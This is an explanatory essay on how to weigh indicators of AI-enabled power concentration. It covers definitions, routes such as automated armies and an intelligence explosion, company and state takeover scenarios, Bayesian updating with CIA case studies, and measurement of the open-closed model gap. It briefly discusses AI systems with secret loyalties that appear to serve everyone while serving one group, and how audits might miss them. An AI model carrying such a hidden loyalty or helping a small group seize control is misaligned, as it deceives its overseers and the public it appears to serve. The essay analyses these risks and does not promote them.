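# How diagnostic and how timely are indicators of AI power concentration?

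## What power concentration means and what could be watched for it

AI power concentration occurs when a very small group of people uses its control of artificial intelligence to gain a control over society that others can no longer check. Dictatorships and monopolies have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to go along, and advanced AI might remove that dependence. Because nobody can observe in advance whether this will happen, people who estimate the risk look for indicators, which are things they can observe within months or a few years that could change their estimates. Possible indicators include a few companies buying most of the world's AI chips and a government deciding which AI systems the public may use.

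Concern about AI power concentration is no longer fringe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named it as one of two dangers that could derail AI progress, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The panel put power centralisation among the five most severe, with a chance above 10% of catastrophic harm within five years even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so this figure is not the chance of a small group taking over. Saeri and colleagues also describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

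### Two definitions

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Their definition of the extreme case has three components: AI enables one actor, or a small group of actors, to acquire power; the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people; and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows very rich from AI but does nothing more meets only the first component.

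Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines power concentration differently, as a small number of people ending up making all of the important decisions about the future. She expects these people to entrench themselves, but she doesn't make entrenchment part of the definition. She also excludes AI systems that take power for themselves. Seizing a single government would not meet her definition, since no institution today makes all of the important decisions.

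The two definitions give different results in borderline cases. If a clique ran the world for six years and then fell, that would meet Hadshar's definition but not Stead and Hobbs's, because it was reversed. Or suppose one country's economy far outgrows the rest of the world's while its own politics stay plural. Stead and Hobbs list this among the forms that economic disempowerment could take, whereas Hadshar would count it only if a handful of people then took over that country.

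Entrenchment is a difficult component to use as a warning sign. It accounts for much of the harm, but by the time it is obvious, little can be done about it. A more workable test is whether others can still check the group's power. This can change from year to year, and there is evidence to observe, such as whether the group obeys a court order or whether a board can dismiss its chief executive.

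### What there is to control

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on data, and the amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, training compute in notable frontier runs has grown around 4.5 times a year since 2010. Few organisations can pay for training on this scale. Hadshar cites an estimate that training a single model, Grok-4, cost $480 million.

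The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model for customers as a service, so it can raise the price, alter the model or cut a customer off. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has no practical way to recall the copies. The open-closed gap is how far the best open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed model, in months or in score. It excludes models that a developer has built but not released.

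Developers can also train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This technique, called distillation, can be a cheap way to catch up. It also makes catching up harder to interpret, since a developer with a good student model may still depend on access to a teacher model.

### Routes to concentration

AI could concentrate power most directly by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. Hadshar gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. An undertaking that large has to persuade its workers that what it is doing is at least tolerable. Dictators also rely on officers and officials who can desert them. If AI systems that follow orders take over this work, people lose the power to refuse along with their jobs. Soldiers and police matter most. Hadshar recalls that 60 troops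 deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and such small forces succeed when the rest of the army stays out. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but none has yet had an army made up largely of machines. The risk in that case would depend heavily on whose orders the machines follow and on whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty, which is training that makes a system appear to serve everyone while it advances the interests of one person or group.

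A second route is a runaway lead in AI research. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can use its models to build better models, which then do the next round of research faster. This feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion, might put the first developer to reach it far ahead. How far ahead depends on how strong the feedback is and how close rivals are when it begins, because a rival a few months behind can start the same process before the lead becomes decisive. Hadshar acknowledges that the explosion may fizzle out or never happen. Stead and Hobbs point out that someone could also take the lead without doing research, by hacking the best systems or seizing them by force or by law.

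AI could also concentrate income. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to whoever owns the AI, and governments that drew their revenue from AI companies would benefit less from keeping voters healthy and content. In the extreme case, one actor would outgrow the rest of the world combined. According to Hadshar, that actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and not worry that factions inside it might later outgrow the others in the same way. No country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns 1%.

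These routes can strengthen one another. Secrecy, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns can also strengthen them by interfering with what people can find out. Hadshar doubts that such interference would concentrate power by itself, but it would also keep the people watching the indicators from seeing what is happening.

### Three scenarios

In the dispersed scenario, several independent organisations hold frontier AI and working checks constrain them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a similar outcome among those that might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. In that outcome, progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. For example, a hospital group in 2032 might drop its AI supplier over a price rise and have another running within the month, while the old supplier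 loses a lawsuit and pays what the court orders.

In the company scenario, one or a few companies dominate. Hadshar's invented example is Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into a classified project under a nine-member council. Apex takes three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, executives at Apex and one other company could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Although the project officially put the government in charge of AI, in practice the companies control the government.

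In the state scenario, one government, or a faction within it, is dominant. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes political leaders, elected or not, who use AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue any opposition. For example, a president whose security service runs on obedient AI could have police detain the organisers of a protest before it forms, and no officer would be in a position to refuse. However, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

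Corporate and state power concentration seem to differ a good deal in probability, which is a reason to consider them separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives some support for combining them, since it treats them as distinct patterns with similar outcomes for the individual. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the forecaster nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that probability involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates with wide ranges, but if they are even roughly right, someone who tracks only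 corporate market shares would miss most of the risk.

A remedy for one kind of power concentration can also make another kind more likely. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes a company power grab harder but may, as Hadshar notes, make one by officials easier. News that a government has blocked a model's release might likewise make the company scenario less probable and the state scenario more probable. On a single question about whether power is concentrated, the two changes could cancel, and the news would seem to have no effect. The boundary between company and state is already in dispute. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that the United States has no predictable balance between AI firms and the government, and cites the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

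The number of developers is also not enough to show how concentrated power is. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, has arranged five AI futures by speed of progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The second axis covers who builds frontier AI, but not who can overrule the builders. Power would not be dispersed if there were five developers and no court or legislature could restrain them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly that neither concentrated nor diffuse access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions.

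### What an indicator is

An indicator is something to be watched, such as Nvidia's share of the AI chip market. A reading is what someone found for that indicator at a given time, such as Stead and Hobbs's figure of 83% by value for the first quarter of 2026.

Something counts as an indicator if it turns up more often in one scenario than in another, and a likelihood ratio measures how much more often. It need not be a cause. A large holding of chips is both an indicator and a cause, since chips let their owner train stronger models. Published test scores are only a symptom, because a ban on publishing them would remove the reading without changing who holds power. An indicator also differs from a forecast, which is a probability assigned to an outcome, such as the 23% above. Indicator readings are among the things that should change a forecast, but two people can agree on every reading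 and still make different forecasts, because they started from different probabilities or because they disagree about what the readings mean.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that monitoring needs trigger conditions, such as a set level of a market concentration index, to signal when someone should step in. Some possible indicators come from works like this one, and others come from the routes to power concentration themselves. For example, an outsider could in principle have measured several things in Hadshar's Apex story, including the companies' share of federal tax revenue and the computing power that a merger would have combined.

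| Candidate indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Open-closed gap | How far the best open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed model, in months or in score |
| Leader's margin | How far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one |
| Unreleased lead | How much stronger developers' internal models are than those the public can use, and for how long |
| AI share of AI research | The part of a developer's research and engineering that AI does in place of staff |
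| Compute shares | The fraction of the world's AI chips and data-centre capacity that the largest owners hold |
| Market concentration | How the revenue from AI divides among companies |
| State control over releases | Whether a government can delay, restrict or reverse the release of a model, and how often it does |
| State-company ties | Exclusive contracts, public shareholdings, shared boards and national AI projects |
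| Automation of force | How much military and police work AI does, and whose orders the systems accept |
| Labour's share of income | The part of national income that goes to wages |
| Public dependence on AI revenue | The part of a government's tax income that comes from AI companies |
| Outside checks | Whether courts, legislatures and auditors can inspect AI developers and state users of AI, and make their decisions stick |

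Four questions apply to every row. Is a given reading much more likely in some of the three scenarios than in others? How much does the reading move for unrelated reasons, such as a changed test or a release that slipped by a month? Can the companies and governments being observed change the reading without changing the underlying condition? Does the warning come early enough for a response to work?

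## How a likelihood ratio weighs one observation

How far an observation should change an estimate depends on how probable the observation was under each scenario. Bayes' rule calculates the new odds from the odds before the observation and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one scenario divided by its probability under another.

### The rule in odds form

Let C stand for the claim that power is concentrating, D for the claim that it is not, and E for an observation. P(C) is the probability of C before the observation, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing E if C is true. There are two ways to calculate the probability that C is true and E also occurs: P(C) × P(E | C), or P(E) × P(C | E). They must give the same answer, so

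P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E)

The same equation holds for D. Dividing the equation for C by the equation for D removes P(E), which is convenient, because nobody then has to estimate how probable the observation was overall:

P(C | E) / P(D | E) = [P(C) / P(D)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | D)]

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone gives C a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then observe something three times as likely if C is true as if C is false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. The same ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 50% to 75%, but a probability of 1% only to about 3%. A scenario that starts out improbable can therefore remain so even after a strong observation.

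Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

With logarithms to base 2, each unit is a doubling of the odds, and the example becomes roughly −3.2 + 1.6 = −1.6. Ratios of 3 and 1/3 are equally strong in opposite directions, so they cancel, and a ratio of 1 adds nothing. The log ratios of several observations can be added if the observations are independent of one another within each scenario, but indicators of AI power concentration often are not.

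A striking event can have a likelihood ratio of 1. If a company announces the largest data centre ever built, someone who thinks the announcement had a 95% chance under every scenario has no reason to change any estimate. The same is true of a rare event, such as the sudden resignation of a laboratory's head, if it had a 2% chance under every scenario. Only the ratio matters, so an event with probabilities of 2% and 1% under two scenarios is as informative as one with probabilities of 80% and 40%.

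Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives an example from the CIA's work on the Middle East in the 1970s. An Israeli finance minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst judges that the minister would almost certainly say this (99%) if Israel were planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days, but would probably say it (80%) even if Israel were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so the statement raises a 10% chance of an offensive only to 12%. Reading the 99% as the chance of war would be a bad mistake.

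### Updating three scenarios

With more than two scenarios, an analyst multiplies each scenario's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that scenario, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The table shows this calculation for a merger between two leading AI laboratories within the next two years. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Scenario | Prior | Probability of a merger | Product | Posterior |
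|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Company | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| State | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The merger nearly doubles the probability of the company scenario, although the dispersed scenario remains the most probable. The dispersed and state scenarios both become less probable, but a merger is equally probable under each, so the ratio between them stays at 7 to 1. An observation can therefore be diagnostic for one pair of scenarios (the likelihood ratio of company to dispersed is 2.5) and useless for another.

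The arithmetic assumes that exactly one of the scenarios will come true. Schweitzer's colleagues treated their four hypotheses about the Middle East as mutually exclusive, although they might not have been, and knew that the list was incomplete. AI scenarios can also overlap or leave outcomes out, so people who compare estimates have to agree beforehand where a mixed case such as Hadshar's Apex AI story belongs. They can also reserve a few per cent for outcomes that nobody has listed. They should not give an observation a probability of zero under a scenario unless it is truly impossible there, because if it occurs, the scenario's probability drops to zero and no later evidence can raise it. Schweitzer advises using a very small number instead.

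### Scenarios with several cases inside them

The dispersed scenario covers many situations. In some, half a dozen laboratories are prosperous and have little reason to merge. In others, several laboratories are short of money and sell themselves to a rival, but courts and legislatures still restrain the laboratories that remain. The probability of a merger under the dispersed scenario is the average of its probability in each situation, weighted by how probable that situation is if the scenario is true.

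If a merger in the dispersed scenario has a 10% chance when laboratories are prosperous and a 50% chance when they are struggling, and prosperity has three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, the figure in the table. If struggling laboratories had three quarters of the weight instead, the average would be 0.4, and the ratio of company to dispersed would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. With the same priors, the merger would then leave the probability of the dispersed scenario at 0.70 and raise that of the company scenario only to 0.25. Two people who agree on how laboratories behave in good times and bad could therefore still differ by a factor of two on the likelihood ratio, because they weight those conditions differently.

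Combining the company and state scenarios has a similar effect. With the priors above, a merger has a 40% chance if power is concentrating in either way, which gives a ratio of 2 relative to the dispersed scenario. But someone who agrees with the forecaster nonplus that most of the danger comes from heads of government might assign priors of 0.20 to the state scenario and 0.10 to the company scenario, which would lower the ratio to 1.5.

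In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick describes how evidence can become less diagnostic just when people need a warning. For example, a large power might spend weeks threatening a small neighbour and putting its forces on alert, then move troops to the border. The troop movement is weak evidence of a coming invasion, though it looks strong in hindsight if one follows. The earlier threats and alerts have already ruled out the possibility that the large power is doing nothing extreme. If it isn't going to invade, it must be applying every pressure short of invasion, and it would then be almost as likely to move troops as if it were going to invade. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Zlotnick thought experienced colleagues would find this problem familiar. Observers of AI could face it too if they start to explain each new sign of concentration as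 hard bargaining in a tough market.

### Signs that fail to appear

If a merger within two years had a 50% chance under the company scenario and a 20% chance under the other two, the chance of no merger was 50% under the company scenario and 80% under the others. With the same priors, seeing no merger lowers the probability of the company scenario from 20% to about 14% and raises that of the dispersed scenario to about 76%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result was beforehand, must equal the prior, so anyone who would become more worried after a merger must become somewhat less worried if none happens.

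People easily overlook such evidence because news reports events. Schweitzer's remedy was to add an item to the analysts' list whenever it seemed necessary, asking how probable it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur.

The absence of a sign is weak evidence, however, if someone would have hidden it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, discusses the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see preparations if India was concealing them. The same question applies to secret loyalties in AI systems. If auditors would find a well-hidden one only one time in ten, then a clean audit has a 90% chance when one exists and a nearly 100% chance when none does. The likelihood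 ratio is about 0.9, so a clean audit should barely lower the estimated probability of a secret loyalty.

### Likelihood ratios at the CIA

The CIA began to study this method in the late 1960s. In the tests that Zlotnick describes, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item and never restated their view of whether war was coming. A computer used each ratio to update the odds. If an analyst thought a deployment to a border was twice as probable before a war as otherwise, the ratio was 2. The argument for dividing the work this way was that people seemed better at judging single items than at combining them. The division also gave analysts less reason to defend what they had said before.

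Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports a live trial. In August 1969 some intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might attack China within a month. Six senior analysts from six offices gave estimates of the chance ranging from 20% to 85%. Each week in September they gave a new direct estimate. They also listed the relevant events, including things that had not happened, and judged how probable each event was with and without a coming war. For five of the six, the probability calculated from these judgements was always below the direct estimate. No attack came, so an official would have done better to follow the calculated figures.

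A single case in which war didn't break out is weak evidence for the method, since any method that leaned towards predicting calm would have done well. Schweitzer's later reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East have the same weakness. He found that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than analysts' intuition did, but none of the hostilities in question occurred during the periods studied. Zlotnick had anticipated this problem. Most weeks resemble the week before, so a fair test of a warning method needs many surprises, and nobody can choose in advance which crises will provide them. There are no past cases of extreme AI power concentration on which to test a method.

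The tests were more useful for finding where the method is hard to apply, such as when the evidence itself influences the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to do this if missiles were on their way, which suggests a ratio above 1, yet he presumably hoped the warning would make a shipment less likely. A new law that lets courts inspect AI developers would raise the same difficulty, because legislators are more likely to pass it when they see a danger, and the law reduces that danger. Zlotnick solves this by imagining even odds before the news and estimating the odds after it. Because the prior odds are 1, the odds after the news equal the likelihood ratio, with both effects included.

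Evidence also becomes less informative over time. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union gave assurances that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. These were some evidence of its policy that summer, but governments change their minds. A laboratory's promise to share control of its models would similarly become weaker evidence as its leadership and finances changed. Schweitzer dealt with this by dropping old items and recalculating from a fixed span of recent evidence.

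### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) described an eight-step procedure for analysts that needs no numbers, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, lists the evidence and arguments, and draws up a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. The analyst then deletes items that don't help to separate the hypotheses, ranks the hypotheses by trying to disprove them, and checks how far the ranking depends on a few critical items. Finally, the analyst reports on all the hypotheses, including the unlikely ones, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

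The central idea of Heuer's matrix is to work across the rows, asking how well each item of evidence fits every hypothesis. Most people instead pick a favourite hypothesis and look for support, which they usually find because most evidence fits several hypotheses. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which helps a doctor tell that a patient is ill but hardly helps identify the illness. Working across the rows shows when an item fits several hypotheses about equally well and so does little to distinguish them. A likelihood ratio makes the same comparison in numbers, and Heuer allows analysts to put probabilities in the cells.

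ACH departs from Bayes' rule in how it combines evidence. The analyst considers only the evidence that is inconsistent with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least inconsistent evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example that scores evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). One hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, and a rival scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours the rival, because its only negative score is closer to zero. ACH also has no step for prior probabilities. It would handle the laboratory merger badly. A merger is consistent with all three scenarios, so an analyst might well delete it, even though it is 2.5 times as probable under one scenario as under the others.

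Mandel and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other half worked as they liked and got the training afterwards. All of them judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda and the Dengo were under 40, against 10% of the other two tribes, so his being under 40 was strong evidence that he belonged to one of those two tribes but did not help to tell which. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was Conda and a 31% chance that he was Dengo.

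ACH did not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate. They were off by 0.26 on average with ACH and by 0.21 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers would have been off by 0.33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% with ACH and 154% without. ACH did help the analysts judge diagnosticity. The trained analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of its usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

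The analysts' written workings suggest why. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined them in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, which covers the same 50 people and so is a closer look at the same trial, not a second one. Twenty of the 25 analysts in the ACH group took some account of diagnosticity, compared with eight of the 25 others. But only three in the ACH group used the base rates, which were the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group. Nine of 25 picked the right tribe with ACH, and eight of 24 did without it. Only five of those trained in ACH followed its rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore tested ACH as people practise it, though following the rule more strictly would not have led them to use the base rates.

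A puzzle with exact percentages is unlike ordinary intelligence work. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave vaguer material to 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts. In six cases, participants used a background check and two informants of varying reliability to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had first stated the probabilities they attached to phrases such as "highly likely" and to the informants' ratings, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own numbers implied. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers could check only whether the judgments were consistent with those numbers.

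ACH did not help here either, and its users were slightly less consistent when the same problem came back with the labels switched. They also gave evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss about 32% of the weight they gave to fully diagnostic evidence. Participants in both groups moved too little from 50%. Their own inputs implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from it, but their answers, after adjustment to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

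One explanation is that the bias ACH was designed to correct may be less common than Heuer assumed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not favour confirming evidence. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, a matrix laid out as in ACH did not reduce the bias, but one with the hypotheses in rows did.

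The evidence is limited, and no one has tested ACH on a question as open as who will control AI in ten years. But it supports keeping the row-by-row question and replacing the count of inconsistencies with Bayes' rule. Simple arithmetic can also help. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 people, which cut the error by 61%. Averaging reduced the error of random answers about as much, so little of that gain reflects collective insight. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random answers.

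### The objection that the numbers are invented

In some fields, likelihoods come from records. Schweitzer describes analysts who identified military units in aerial photographs. If a group of ten tanks appears in 90% of motorised rifle battalions and 10% of infantry units, seeing one has a likelihood ratio of 9, and analysts could check those percentages against known units. Nobody can check likelihoods for AI power concentration this way. A 20% chance of a merger under the dispersed scenario might be based on how often leading firms merge in competitive industries, but there is no comparable record for the 50% under the company scenario. Critics can fairly say that Bayes' rule then makes a guess look like a measurement.

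Schweitzer concedes that in political analysis the values are "educated guesses" and that people tend to read too much precision into them. The defence is that analysts who avoid numbers are also guessing, but less visibly. Zlotnick reports the argument that disagreement is no less serious when it is implicit, and that people have always put numbers on uncertain events when they bet. Fisk's trial gives this some support. Before it began, the analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could tell who had considered what. Afterwards they could see from the record, for instance, that one analyst thought Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking in September 1969 was irrelevant to the chance of war, while another took it as a strong sign of peace, so the two could argue about the visit directly.

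This is a good reason to write likelihoods down, but it doesn't make them accurate, because six people can agree on a ratio and all be wrong. People can also manipulate stated numbers. When Schweitzer's reports showed analysts' names beside their calculated probabilities, some analysts occasionally chose their inputs to get the result they wanted. This almost stopped once the names were removed. Zlotnick partly sympathized with the pragmatists, who thought that more evidence with well-documented probabilities would do more good than any formal method.

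When the likelihood ratio is a guess, we can still calculate how much the posterior depends on it. If people can agree only that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 6, the 10% prior used earlier gives a posterior between 14% and 40%. If the prior could also be anything from 5% to 20%, the posterior could be anything from 7% to 60%. People with different priors can easily still disagree after interpreting the evidence in the same way. Had Fisk's six analysts all agreed that some event was half as probable if war was coming as if it was not, the lowest estimate of the chance of war would have fallen from 20% to 11%, and the highest only from 85% to 74%.

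With three scenarios, a range of estimates for one likelihood can leave it uncertain whether an observation raises or lowers a scenario's probability. Suppose that estimates of the chance of a merger under the dispersed scenario run from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how much weight people give to struggling laboratories, and that the other illustrative inputs stay the same. After a merger, the company scenario has a probability between 25% and 53%, which is above its prior of 20%. The state scenario has a probability between 5% and 11%, which could be below or above its prior of 10%. People with these estimates could agree that the merger makes company dominance more probable but disagree about whether it makes state dominance more or less probable.

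## Measurement noise and false alarms

Some indicators, such as a merger between two laboratories, are discrete events, but most have to be measured. Estimates published in 2026 of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to about ten. Some of that spread reflects real change during the year, but much of it comes from the choice of tests, the rule for counting two models as equal, and the date of measurement.

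### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it used the index to estimate how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took these steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already available.
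2. Look back through the record of leading models for the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The daily counts averaged four months.

The word "significantly" matters here because an ECI score is an estimate, and a different selection of test results would have given a somewhat different one. Epoch measures this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the index for each new set. It compares the open-weight model with the earlier leader within the same set, because a set with unusually hard tests could lower both their scores. Epoch treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the sets.

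This is a generous rule, since a model that scores lower in 94 sets out of 100 still passes. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average gap would grow to six months, with no change in the models or their scores. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5, so on best estimates Kimi had not caught up. But their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, at 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the two may well count as level under the 5% rule.

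Epoch also measured the gap in points by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best overall score on each day. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. An 8-point gap can still correspond to a lag of only four months, partly because the 5% rule shortens the lag but doesn't change the gap in points.

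In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14) since January 2023. The newer estimate of four months is not clear evidence that the gap has since widened, because it is well inside the earlier interval and the method was different. For the earlier estimate, Epoch took each score that both groups of models had reached and measured how much later the open-weight models reached it. The average therefore excluded scores that no open-weight model had yet reached, for which the lag was still growing.

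Scores on the index also change over time because Epoch recalculates all of them as test results come in. In October 2025, Epoch described its 7-point gap as similar to the gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 data, those two models are less than 3 points apart, although neither had become better or worse. Comparing point gaps from different years therefore requires recalculating both on the same version of the index.

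### Release dates and the sawtooth

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model and the release of the open-weight model's weights. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed.

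A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears. The gap in points instead stays level between releases, rises when a closed developer extends its lead and falls when an open one catches up. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of only five points on the same index on 1 September, and noted that the gap resets with every release cycle.

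Suppose an open-weight developer releases a new leading model every six months, and each one is two months behind at release. The lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. Someone could truthfully report any of these three figures. Raschka's release-day lags, which also include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, all measure the lag at its lowest point in the cycle. Epoch's figure is an average over whole cycles, so it should be larger even if nothing else differs.

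The two methods also measure the lag from different events. Raschka starts when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level, and Epoch starts when the leading closed model became significantly better. If an open-weight model matches a closed leader that is two months old, the lag is two months by Raschka's rule and zero by a literal reading of Epoch's. This probably explains part of the disagreement about Llama 3.1 405B, although the two comparisons also used different indices. Epoch rated the model on par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

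Even a model's release date can be disputed. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until 28 August. Dating the model from its announcement makes the lag two weeks shorter. The lag also depends on which open-weight models are eligible. The best American one on 3 December, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

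### The choice of tests

Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may understate the true gap between open-weight and closed models, partly because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models and partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models more aggressively to the public benchmarks.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this second effect is large. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 45%, and an open-weight model doing the same. The gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there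 can lower the scores. Still, these faults would have to lower scores a lot to explain a four-month difference.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that October that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they advised caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests. Scores also depend on the kind of test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an earlier cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct an exploit, meaning a working attack on a known weakness. In figures that KIberblick took from Z.ai, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of two leading closed models at finding weaknesses but behind both at exploiting them.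 An index made up mostly of exploit tests would therefore rate it lower against those models than an index of tests for finding weaknesses.

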